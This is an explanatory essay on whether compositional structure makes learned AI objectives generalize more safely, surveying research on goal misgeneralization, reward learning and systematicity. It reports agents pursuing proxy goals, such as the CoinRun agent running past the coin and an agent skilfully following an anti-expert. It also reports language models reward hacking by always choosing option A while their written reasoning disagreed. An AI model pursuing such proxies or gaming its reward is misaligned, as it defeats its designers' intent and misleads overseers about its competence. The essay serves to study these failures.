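# Does Compositional Structure Make Learned Objectives Generalize More Safely Off-Distribution?

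## Learned objectives, how they go wrong, and where structure can be added

A learned objective is the goal that a trained AI system pursues in practice. It can differ from the goal its designers intended because training shapes the system's behaviour without directly specifying its goal. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called an agent takes actions in an environment, a reward function scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network so that high-scoring actions become more likely. If two goals lead to the same actions in every training situation, the reward cannot favour one over the other. The difference shows only when the agent goes off-distribution, into situations that differ systematically from those in training.

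Compositional structure is one possible protection. It means building goals, decisions or rewards from explicit, reusable parts, whereas an end-to-end network maps raw input to output with no hand-built symbolic stage in between. How much it protects depends on which failure it is meant to prevent, and the failures are easiest to tell apart in a small video game.

### The CoinRun experiment

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how agents cope with levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of each level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The level ends when the character collects the coin, hits an obstacle or uses up 1,000 time steps, and only collecting the coin earns a reward.

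Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used this layout in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to give the first experimental demonstration of a learned goal going wrong while the agent kept its skill. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen, and they trained it on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 points for the coin, which was always against the wall at the right-hand end of the level. They then moved the coin to a random reachable spot and let the agent play without further training. It still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

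The failure is hard to measure because an agent that always runs right will hit some coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reran the experiment with their own scoring on 50,000 test levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, and a crude policy that only moves or jumps to the right got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the difference plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran a cleaner check in their own replication by making the coin invisible, and the agent's average reward hardly changed.

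Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with an algorithm that has two components, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates rose towards the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic still gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, but the actor carried on through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. The critic had learned to value being at the wall, the actor had learned to move right, and neither objective involved coins.

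Both are proxy goals, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines as reward functions that call for much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations but radically different behaviour in some new ones. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to tend to learn proxies that use simpler features than the intended goal or give more frequent feedback. Going right is presumably easier to learn than getting the coin. Randomising the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result, so this tendency can be changed.

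CoinRun is now mainly of historical interest as a test, but language models can fail in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned a set of maths word problems into four-option questions, put the correct answer at option A in all 1,266 training questions, and rewarded models for choosing correctly. When the options were then shuffled, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, chose A 99% of the time and scored about 26%, roughly what guessing would give. The same model scored about 67% after training on shuffled options. Models often reasoned soundly in writing but chose the wrong option. In the slightly larger Qwen2.5-3B, a language model acting as judge found this mismatch on 66% of test questions, while a mechanical check that compared the last number in the reasoning with the right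 answer found it on only 19%, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on how it is measured. The largest Qwen2.5 models mostly resisted the shortcut, but Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82% to 31%.

### Wrong goal, lost skill, wrong reward

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though its training reward was correct. It differs from capability misgeneralization, in which the system becomes incompetent in new situations, whatever its goal.

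Shah and colleagues show both in a single agent. It moves around a 3D world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the edge of the map. This is a loss of capability and does little harm. When they replace the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent follows it skilfully and keeps incurring penalties, even though it can observe its past reward. It ends with a reward far below zero, whereas an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have ended with 0 or 1.

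A wrongly specified reward is a different problem from goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls it goal misspecification, meaning that the training objective fails to capture what the designers want. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by how a badly behaving system scores on the reward that trained it, which is well after misspecification and poorly after goal misgeneralization.

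Failures in real systems can be hard to classify as misspecification or goal misgeneralization, and both can occur together. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model fine-tuned on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned "give an informative answer" from innocuous questions and applied that to a harmful one. But the human raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers. Shah and colleagues leave the case open. The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to add structure, because a better-built reward can fix misspecification without reducing goal misgeneralization, which occurred in CoinRun even though its reward was already about as explicit as a reward can be.

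The two 2022 papers make the definition precise in different ways. Langosco and colleagues stay within RL and compare two explanations of an agent's path. Either an "agent" pursuing some reward function produced it, or a "device" that maps each observation to an action by a fixed rule did. Each explanation assigns the path a probability, averaged over all the candidate reward functions or all the candidate rules. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the test reward is low and the agent explanation is more probable. They tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability of "agent" for a path that headed efficiently to the goal's former location, and 7% for one that wandered at random until it reached a memorised route. However, they had scripted these paths themselves, and they concede that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

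Shah and colleagues drop the restriction to RL and add a condition. They call a model "capable" of a task if a little prompting or fine-tuning is enough to make it do the task well. Goal misgeneralization then requires that the model be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, but that its behaviour fit some other goal instead.

The added condition can change how a failure is classified. Suppose the CoinRun agent ran past the coin because its network could not recognise a coin in the middle of a level, and a small amount of retraining would not help. Langosco and colleagues would still call this a goal failure, since the agent acts purposefully and earns little reward. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure. Structured perception might well fix the recognition problem, but describing that result as a safer goal would be correct only under Langosco and colleagues' definition.

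*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a training environment ambiguous when two objectives have the same best policies throughout training. It proves that if the two objectives diverge badly elsewhere, a training method that may output any fully capable agent may output one that pursues the wrong objective. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens, and it covers only methods that have no preference among capable agents. Compositional structure could supply a preference by favoring certain parts and combinations, but it would help only if it favored agents that pursue the intended objective, and the proof doesn't show whether it would.

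### How one tells that an agent has a goal

All of these definitions attribute goals to a model based on its behaviour. Shah and colleagues state that the model need not represent a goal internally, or "desire" anything, for the attribution to hold. The difficulty is that many different goals fit any given behaviour.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use a mouse in a maze to show that the same behavior can fit many goals. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it may or may not still want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. If the maze contains no cheese, aimless wandering is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. That may be right as philosophy, but it matters less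 for experiments like CoinRun, which only need to distinguish between a few specified goals. Moving the coin separates "get the coin" from "go right", and the permeable wall separates "go right" from "go to the wall". Each new intervention rules out some alternative goals, but never all of them.

A model can also get low reward when it has no rival goal but doesn't fully use its capabilities. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures how fully a model uses them by dividing its score above that of a random policy by the score above random that full use would have earned. For most of the models tested on block-stacking tasks, this ratio was below 1. For example, a model that could estimate a block's height well from repeated noisy measurements would take too few of them when measuring was only one step in a larger task.

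*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that no established method for attributing goals exists. The researchers tested a language-model agent in a grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal square, and it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs. But it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its wasted moves went towards the key. The success rate alone would have hidden almost all of this pull, which is one reason they also examine the model's internal activations.

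### What compositional structure is, and the five places for it

The instruction "reach the red key, then the door, never the lava" has parts that stand for things and properties (red, key, door, lava) and parts that combine them (reach, then, never). A representation is compositional when such parts are reusable and the meaning of the whole follows from the parts and how they are combined. A system that handles this instruction compositionally can also handle "reach the red door, then the key, never the lava". This ability to handle new combinations of the same parts is called systematicity.

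By contrast, a network that receives the same instruction as "task 14" may perform the task perfectly with no internal representation of lava. If the lava always lay along the bottom of the room in training, "stay off the bottom row" would work just as well there, which is the same mistake as in CoinRun. In the structured version, "never the lava" is a separate clause that an engineer can test by moving the lava. But something must still connect the word "lava" to actual lava, a link known as symbol grounding. If the lava detector has learned to respond to the bottom row instead, the agent can walk into lava placed elsewhere even though the formula is correct.

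Splitting a goal into parts can also reveal an ambiguity without resolving it. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The target in training was both yellow and a line, so the reward did not determine which feature mattered.

Designers can put structure in five places:

1. What the agent perceives. It receives a list of objects with their positions and properties, and no longer has to work from raw pixels.
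2. The policy, meaning the rule that turns perceptions into actions. This can be a short program or a decision tree.
3. The goal it is given. An instruction or logical formula, such as the one about the key, the door and the lava, comes in as an input that the designers can change.
4. The reward. Several named criteria, each with its own score, replace one opaque number.
5. The written principles it is trained on. For language models, these are documents in ordinary language that state how the model should behave, often with reasons.

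Adding structure in one of these places does not automatically add it to the others. An agent that perceives the coin as a distinct object with coordinates can still learn to run to the right instead of to the coin. A network trained on a reward with clearly separated criteria may still have no such separation inside it. Written principles are the newest and least formal of the five places. The best-known method that uses them is Constitutional AI, which builds normative principles into training. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the original experiments did not establish that the method works for tasks with many steps.

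### Three meanings of "safer"

A claim that structure makes a system safer can answer any of three questions:

- Does the system learn the intended goal more often?
- Does it generalize more competently?
- If it has learned a wrong goal, can people find and correct that more easily?

A toy case from Shah and colleagues shows that the answers can differ for the same system. An assistant books flights for Alice and scores each one as a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops, and whether it is at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three features, and stops most of all. The assistant has to infer these weights from her past bookings. In one booking, she chose a non-stop night flight at a price of 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. Under her true weights, these flights score −10, −12 and −13, which explains her choice. Weights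 of 1, −5 and 2 give scores of 9, 1 and 3, which explain it equally well, but would mean that she enjoys expensive flights at night. Her other recorded booking also fits both sets of weights. An assistant that settles on the second set then books the worst flight on the next list.

Every part of this reward is explicit, but that structure does not make the intended goal more likely to emerge. It does help with correcting the goal, because anyone who reads the three weights will see the plus sign in front of the cost and can change it by hand.

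Readable policies offer a similar advantage. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree. The agent had learned to cross a room in which the goal and the lava never moved, and reading the tree was enough to show that it had not learned the general task. Armstrong and colleagues achieved something comparable in CoinRun with a proprietary algorithm that forms two explicit hypotheses about the reward. A human can pick the right hypothesis by looking at one image for each. After that single choice and further training on the new levels without any true reward, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time.

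More competent generalization is the most doubtful of the three as a measure of safety. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain why using the example of an agent that plans with two learned models. A transition model predicts which state will follow each action, and a reward model scores the predicted states. The agent considers many sequences of actions and takes the one with the highest predicted total. If engineers improve the transition model, the agent makes fewer blunders. But if the reward model has a systematic error, better predictions only help the agent reach the states that the reward model scores too highly. Similarly, the agent in the anti-expert experiment lost so much because it could navigate.

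Compositional structure matters here because recombining familiar parts in new ways is itself a competence. An agent that has learned keys, doors and lava as separate concepts can form plans that no training level required, including plans that pursue a proxy goal. Better recombination on a benchmark therefore suggests safer behavior only if the agent's goal is right, or if someone will catch it when it is wrong.

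The argument assumes that a failing system pursues its wrong goal consistently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) question whether capable models fail that way. They split a model's errors into bias, which repeats across attempts, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. In Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, variance made up a larger share of the errors as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. They therefore expect AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

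Those models date from 2025 and are well behind the current ones. The finding also concerns the share of error that is scattered, which can rise even as scattered and systematic errors both become rarer. Most of the tests were ordinary questions and coding problems, and no one had set up the training to reward a proxy. When Mishra and colleagues did set up training that way, there was little scatter to measure, because their 1.5-billion-parameter model picked option A on 99 questions out of 100.

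## Formal results on when structure settles what is learned

When two goals receive the same reward throughout training, something other than the reward must determine which one is learned. Explicit parts can do this on their own only if they cannot express one of the goals. This underdetermination argument needs no experiment because it follows from what "the same reward" means.

### Two goals that fit equally well

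Suppose the designers of an agent for a game like CoinRun restrict its goals to a small language. A goal is either "reach" followed by the name of an object, such as "coin" or "right wall", or two goals joined by "and". Since the coin is always against the right wall in training, at least three goals fit the data perfectly: "reach coin", "reach right wall", and "reach coin and reach right wall".

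The usual tie-breaker is a preference for short descriptions. The first two goals have two symbols each and the joint goal has five, if "right wall" counts as one symbol. If the learning program starts each goal with a weight that halves for every symbol, the weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/32. Since all three goals fit the data equally well, training does not change these proportions, even with a million more levels of the same kind. The intended goal and the proxy each end up with 47% of the total weight, and the joint goal with 6%.

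Even the tie between the two goals depends on which concepts have single names. If the designers have a name for the right wall but have to spell out the coin as "small round yellow thing", the proxy has the shorter description, so a preference for simplicity favors it. If they have a name for the coin but have to spell out the wall, the same preference favors the intended goal. The result therefore mostly reflects the designers' choice of vocabulary. The title of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) states a related limit.

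One way to rule out a proxy goal is to leave it out of the vocabulary. If there is no term for "right wall", only "reach coin" fits the training data. But the designers have to think of the proxy in advance and make sure the remaining words can't be combined to express it, as in "move right until the level ends". The word "coin" must also refer to actual coins.

Training data that separates the goals can also rule out the proxy. If the reward contains no errors, a single level with the coin in the middle and the reward given at the coin eliminates both the proxy and the joint goal. A network without an explicit list of candidate goals probably needs more than one such level. Langosco and colleagues got their large improvement by randomising the coin's position in 2% of levels. So structure may well reduce how much of this data training needs, though this is an inference from the toy case.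 Training still needs some unless the vocabulary already excludes the proxy.

### What behaviour reveals about a reward

Designers who cannot write down a reward often have a program infer one from expert demonstrations or from people's comparisons of different behaviours. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that even unlimited data of this kind can only narrow the reward down to a class of functions that would all have produced the same data. They call such a reward "partially identifiable".

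Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose future rewards count for 10% less with each step of delay, and the reward is changed to give 9 extra points for entering a certain square, but subtract 1 point for each step spent waiting there and 10 points for leaving. Discounted to the moment of entry, the bonus and the penalties cancel exactly, however long the agent stays. The same behaviour is therefore optimal under the original and altered rewards in every environment.

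Other differences between the learned and true rewards stay hidden only while the environment stays the same. For example, an action might have two equally likely outcomes, each truly worth 1 point. A learned reward of 11 for the first outcome and −9 for the second has the same average, so it leads to the same choices. If the first outcome becomes 90% likely after deployment, the action's average learned reward rises to 9, although its true value is still 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that the class contains a reward function giving any chosen average values to all the actions whose outcome probabilities have changed. The theorem covers learning from expert demonstrations, since experts' choices depend only on such averages.

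The theorem requires that the reward can depend on the outcome of an action. If the designers let it depend only on the current state and the action, this particular freedom disappears. Like deleting "right wall" from the vocabulary, this structural restriction helps only if the true reward has the restricted form. Skalse and colleagues also show that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity when each source settles something the other leaves open. They suggest collecting data from several environments, because most sources leave similar things open within one environment.

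Symbolic rewards have the same problem. A reward machine is a small diagram of stages in which events such as "has the key" move a task from one stage to the next and determine the reward. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) recovers such a machine from optimal behaviour, but the recovered machine may only be equivalent to the true one. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) addresses the harder case where the program must also learn the labelling function, which determines which symbols are true at each moment. It too aims for a machine that produces the same policy as the true one. Two such machines could presumably still produce different policies when the environment changes.

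These results concern goals directly, but the goals are reward functions that a program infers and writes down. Applying partial identifiability to a goal hidden in a network's behaviour, as in CoinRun, is an extra step. The step seems safe for claims about what an observer can infer, because someone who watches the agent only in the training levels has the same kind of incomplete evidence.

### When a model adds up what it knows

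A neural network learns by adjusting many weights rather than by choosing from an explicit list of goals, and how it extends its training to new cases depends on how it represents them. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) analyses a case simple enough for exact proofs, in which the inputs are already cleanly divided into parts.

Each input has several components, such as shape, colour and shading. The representation is "compositionally structured" if the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so that a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square. A kernel model trained on the task computes its output for a new input by adding up the training examples' learned weights, each multiplied by that example's similarity to the new input. Kernel models closely approximate neural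 networks whose internal features hardly change during training, such as very wide networks and those that start with large weights.

The main theorem is that such a model is "conjunction-wise additive". Its output for a new input is a sum of values, one for each component and each combination of components that occurred in training. With two components, the output for a training pair is

f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂).

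The last term lets the model memorise any answer for that pair. This term is missing for a new pair because no training example contains both components together. The output is then just f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

This rules out some tasks. Suppose the model must give a positive output when two items belong to the same group and a negative output when they don't. A and B form one group, D and E form another, and the pairs below are all new. Then f₁(A) + f₂(B) and f₁(D) + f₂(E) must both be positive, while f₁(A) + f₂(E) and f₁(D) + f₂(B) must both be negative. But the two positive sums and the two negative sums add up to the same total, so the model cannot get all four right. It therefore cannot, in general, infer that A matches C when A matches B and B matches C. It can infer that A ranks above C when A ranks above B and B ranks above C, because it can give each item a rank and subtract. It can also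 compute "and" and "or", but not "exclusive or" or multiplication.

A goal such as "take the key that matches the door" has the forbidden form. We can infer that a model of this kind could not extend it to new pairs of keys and doors, even if it perceived them clearly. The model would lose skill, though, rather than pursue a different goal.

The restriction applies to this type of model, not to neural networks in general. When Lippl and Stachenfeld trained small networks with initial weights close to zero, which lets the internal features change a lot, the networks did generalize on the matching task. Individual units had learned to treat items from the same group identically.

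#### The memorization leak

A model can also go wrong on tasks that it could in principle solve. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's examples, nine symbols stand for the numbers from −4 to 4, and the model has to learn to add two of them. It sees only the pairs that contain a 0. It gets all of these right but underestimates every new sum by the same factor,

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

p is how many of the numbers the model has seen paired with all the others, and S measures how strongly the representation encodes each single symbol. At S = 0.5, the representation encodes only single symbols. At S = 0.4, it gives each symbol 40% of the weight and the pair as a unit the remaining 20%.

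If S = 0.4 and 0 is the only number that appears in every pairing in training, m is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, so the model's answer to 1 + 2 is 2. If −4, −3, 3 and 4 appear in every pairing instead, m rises to 0.89 and the answer to about 2.67. The error arises because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, spreads the solution over all the available features. Part of each training answer ends up in a term for that specific pair, and a new pair has no such term. The researchers call this a "memorization leak". This is also a failure of skill, since the model has the right rule but applies it too weakly.

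#### Shortcut bias

The second failure looks much more like a proxy goal. It can be illustrated with a machine that sorts items left or right, by shape or by colour depending on a sign. Three of the six shapes and three of the six colours mean "left", and the rest mean "right". In Lippl and Stachenfeld's hardest version of this task, training omits every item whose shape means right and whose colour means left.

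| Shape means | Colour means | Answer if the sign says "shape" | Answer if the sign says "colour" | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | left | left | yes |
| left | right | left | right | yes |
| right | right | right | right | yes |
| right | left | right | left | no |

A model could ignore the item and answer "left" whenever the sign says "shape" and "right" whenever it says "colour". This shortcut is correct for two thirds of the training cases and wrong for all the omitted ones. The kernel models got the omitted cases either all right or all wrong, and those that failed relied heavily on the sign alone. The result depended on how strongly the representation encoded pairs of components compared with single ones, and hence on details such as the network's depth. When training omitted fewer combinations, the shortcut worked for only 9/16 of the training cases and a much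 wider range of models generalized correctly.

In the toy goal language, one contradicting level was enough to eliminate the proxy. Here a third of the training data contradicts the shortcut, but some models still learn it because they can memorise the exceptions. A little separating data can even worsen generalisation. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's smallest case, only the first of two components matters. If the second never changes in training, a model with S = 0.4 responds to new inputs at 67% of its training strength. Adding one example in which the second component changes lowers the response to the remaining combination to 47%, because the example creates a false association between the second component and the answer.

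The shortcut is a rule about answers, so treating it as an analogy for learned goals is again an inference. But the resemblance is close, because the failing model follows a consistent rule that happened to work in most of training.

#### The tests on deep networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained three standard kinds of image network on pictures of handwritten digits or everyday objects instead of the symbols. On addition, the networks' answers to new pairs were too small by a roughly constant factor, and training on more pairings reduced the error. On the sorting task, accuracy on new combinations was above chance when training left out few of them and below chance in the hardest version. A network that had learned nothing would score at chance, so the below-chance accuracy suggests that the networks had learned something that led them to wrong answers on new combinations.

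The exact formulas did not carry over. The theory assumes that a network's internal features barely change during training, but those of the convolutional networks changed substantially. The predicted link between S and the size of the addition error did not appear across 1,800 models that other researchers had trained to separate the factors in simple images. The study did not include large language models. The theory is best taken as an account of which mistakes to expect, and it gives no reliable estimate of their size in a modern system.

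### What scale and coverage can fix

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about ordinary networks in which every layer is trained. Each task combines up to K of M available modules, so the number of possible tasks grows roughly as M to the power K. In the main experiments, each module is a weight matrix, and the sum of the chosen matrices defines a small network. A larger network must reproduce the small network's outputs, given an input and a description of the task. Some combinations of modules never occur in training.

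Bigger networks and more training tasks improved performance on the missing combinations. With 16 modules and at most three per task, the networks accounted for 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs. Performance was similar whether the description listed the modules directly, put them into a sentence or scrambled them reversibly. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

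The accompanying theorem states that for any number of modules M and any error ε, an ordinary network exists that performs all the tasks to within ε using on the order of 1/√ε + M neurons. Memorising every task separately would take exponentially many neurons. The theorem does not prove that training will find such a compact solution, and Redhardt and colleagues describe whether it will as an open question. In the cases they tried, training did find something close to one.

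The two theories conflict less than their titles suggest, because broad coverage fixes the memorization leak in the kernel model too. In the formula for the leak, m approaches 1 as p grows. At S = 0.4, m is 0.67 for p = 1 and would reach 0.98 for p = 20. However, broad coverage cannot help the kernel model with tasks that are not sums.

The scaling result also depends on coverage. Every module must appear in training, and the modules must not fall into groups that never mix. If sixteen modules are split into two such groups of eight, two different task generators can produce identical training data but disagree about tasks that combine modules from both groups. No learner is then guaranteed to get those tasks right, even with a perfect training score, so the underdetermination argument applies even to the most optimistic result. Redhardt and colleagues found that breaking either condition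 harmed generalization, as did including some modules only rarely.

More data doesn't help by itself either. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the quantity and diversity of image data separately and found that generalization depended on diversity. They also prove that in an ideal case, where a network represents an image as a sum of independent contributions from its concepts, two combinations per concept value are enough for perfect generalization. They note that this ideal can break down when concepts have many possible values. One can infer fairly directly that CoinRun's training levels would fall short even in the ideal case, because they show the coin in only one combination, with the right wall.

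Redhardt and colleagues' second set of experiments comes closest to studying goals. The modules are preferences that combine into a reward function, and the network has to choose the best actions in a grid world. With 16 preferences and at most three combined at a time, it chose correctly for new combinations in 92% of cases when the description was simple, and in 82% to 84% when it was scrambled. The network received a complete description of what to pursue, though the researchers acknowledge that real task descriptions can be ambiguous. The experiment therefore shows how well the network acts on new combinations of stated goals, but it doesn't test which goal a network adopts when its training fits two.

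Redhardt and colleagues trained a linear decoder, a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, to identify which modules the current task contained. On unseen tasks, the decoder did so accurately in networks that generalized well and poorly in those that did not. This held even when the input listed the modules explicitly, because the failing networks lost that information in their deeper layers. The relationship was weaker in four image generators, which drew a requested combination correctly more often when a decoder could read its parts from their activations.

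So a network can develop a usable division into parts without a designer building one in, which weakens the case for hand-built structure as a way to make networks competent. The learned division might also help people find wrong goals, since they could in principle check which parts of a task the network represents. But a decoder needs labelled examples of those parts, and it detects what the network represents, which may differ from what the network pursues.

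## The systematicity debate and the benchmarks of recombination

Redhardt and colleagues' networks learned to combine familiar modules in new ways, although nobody had built the modules into them. Cognitive scientists have argued since 1988 about whether ordinary networks can do this reliably, and what it would prove if they could. The argument bears on AI design because designers often build in symbols, objects or programs when they suspect that a network without them will fail on new combinations of familiar parts.

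### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the view that networks of simple connected units can serve as a theory of the mind. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, reconstruct the core of the attack. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human abilities come in bundles. Anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". Nobody has a "punctate" mind, which would grasp the first sentence and be stumped by the second.
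2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. A symbolic system explains it. The system represents the first sentence as I(a, b, c), which contains the relation "introduced" and the three people as separate parts in fixed positions. Whatever can build that expression can also build I(b, c, a).
4. A network does not explain it. The network may represent the whole sentence as a single pattern of activity in which nothing stands for Ann, so the ability to represent one sentence does not guarantee the ability to represent the other.
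5. Therefore the mind is a symbolic system at the level psychologists study, and a network can at most describe how the brain implements that system.

The same reasoning covers inference. A symbolic system infers "someone introduced Bill to Claire" from I(a, b, c) by replacing the constant a with a variable, and it can do the same with b or c. A network that has learned this inference may still be unable to conclude that Ann introduced someone to Claire.

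Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued from "productivity", the ability to understand endlessly many sentences. That argument has to idealise people's abilities, since no one lives long enough to show an unlimited one. As Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, the argument from systematicity reaches the same conclusion from a weaker assumption, that anyone who can understand some sentences can also understand related ones.

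The fourth premise is about explanation, though it is easy to misread as a prediction that networks will fail. Goodale and Mascarenhas give the example of a language with only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four handles this language perfectly and is probably the most efficient way to store it. But if every speaker has all four sentences, and never just three, the list does not explain why. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents the argument as a dilemma for connectionists. Either networks cannot match systematic human behaviour and so are poor models of the mind, or they match it by implementing a symbolic system, and that system is what explains the behaviour.

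### The connectionist replies

Paul Smolensky, one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's chief opponents, accepted that symbolic systems are systematic almost automatically and that making networks systematic takes considerable ingenuity. But he rejected their conclusion and proposed networks that bind each word to its role in the sentence. Each word has a vector (a list of numbers), and so does each role, such as "lover" or "beloved". The network multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in its role's vector, producing a table called a tensor product. The sum of these tables represents the sentence.

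For example, let John be (1, 0) and Mary (0, 1), and let the lover's role be (1, 0) and the beloved's (0, 1). Adding the vectors for John and Mary without their roles gives (1, 1), whoever loves whom. With roles, "John loves Mary" becomes a table with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and "Mary loves John" becomes one with the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying either table by the lover's role vector gives the vector for the person who loves. A network of this kind that can represent one sentence can represent the other, but only because its designer supplied the roles and the rule for combining them. Smolensky's reply therefore does little to defend networks without built-in structure. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that connectionist explanations of systematicity have so far always needed strong constraints on the architecture.

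Another reply targets the third premise. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses the work of the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, who concluded that compositionality does not entail systematicity. For example, a symbolic grammar with a rule that only Ann may introduce people could express I(a, b, c) but not I(b, a, c). Goodale and Mascarenhas respond that such a grammar needs an extra restriction, which would require special justification, whereas a network can be unsystematic without any.

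The dispute is about what each kind of system does by default, so the choice of parts matters to an engineer. *What makes Models Compositional?* (2024) describes earlier work in which modular systems could generalize to new combinations and general-purpose ones did not. The modular systems also failed when their modules did not match the parts of the task.

### Systematic behaviour and systematic representation

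A network can give the right answers to every recombined sentence without representing the parts separately. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) criticise researchers for often conflating systematic behaviour with systematic representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations, but most benchmarks test behaviour.

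Animal psychologists have faced the same problem. In one well-known task, an animal sees two identical shapes and then must choose between another identical pair and a mismatched pair. For years researchers took success as evidence that the animal had a concept of "same". Later experiments showed that some animals were responding only to how varied a set of items was.

Vegner and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which a network represents the parts but doesn't use them. A transformer (the type of network behind current language models) had learned a task with recombinable hidden variables, and researchers could read these variables from its activations. But it failed on new combinations until the researchers added a second network that received the decoded variables directly. This is a reason to be careful with decoders like the one Redhardt and colleagues used.

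The evidence on what transformers represent is mixed. One transformer trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan was excellent at predicting the next turn, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible roads, and far fewer of its routes were valid when researchers forced it to take detours. However, large language models seem to have "binding vectors" that tie entities together in a sentence, which is at least reminiscent of Smolensky's proposal.

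To assess systematic behaviour, Vegner and colleagues recommend three levels of difficulty that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A weakly systematic learner handles new combinations only if each word has already appeared in the same grammatical position. A quasi-systematic learner can also do this inside embedded clauses. A strongly systematic learner, like a person, can handle words in positions where it has never seen them. The levels are useful because a weakly systematic learner can pass a benchmark that appears to test for strong systematicity.

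### Four benchmarks and their early scores

#### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN in *Generalization without Systematicity*. SCAN is a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and the learner has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. For instance, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left twice, jump once and walk three times.

Lake and Baroni (2018) trained recurrent networks, which read a command word by word, to translate commands into sequences of actions. When the training left out a random fifth of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of them right. In another test, the training included "jump" only on its own, but included all the combinations of other verbs, such as "run twice". The best network then got 1.2% of commands like "jump twice" right. On commands that required longer action sequences than any in training, the best score was 20.8%.

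The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3% accuracy, probably because the left-turn action also occurs in many other commands, such as "walk left", so the training data included examples of how it combines. Accuracy on "jump" rose to 38.3% after 8 combined commands and 88.4% after 32, whereas a person would presumably need none. Even the successful networks made odd errors. For example, one translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got "jump right and turn left" wrong.

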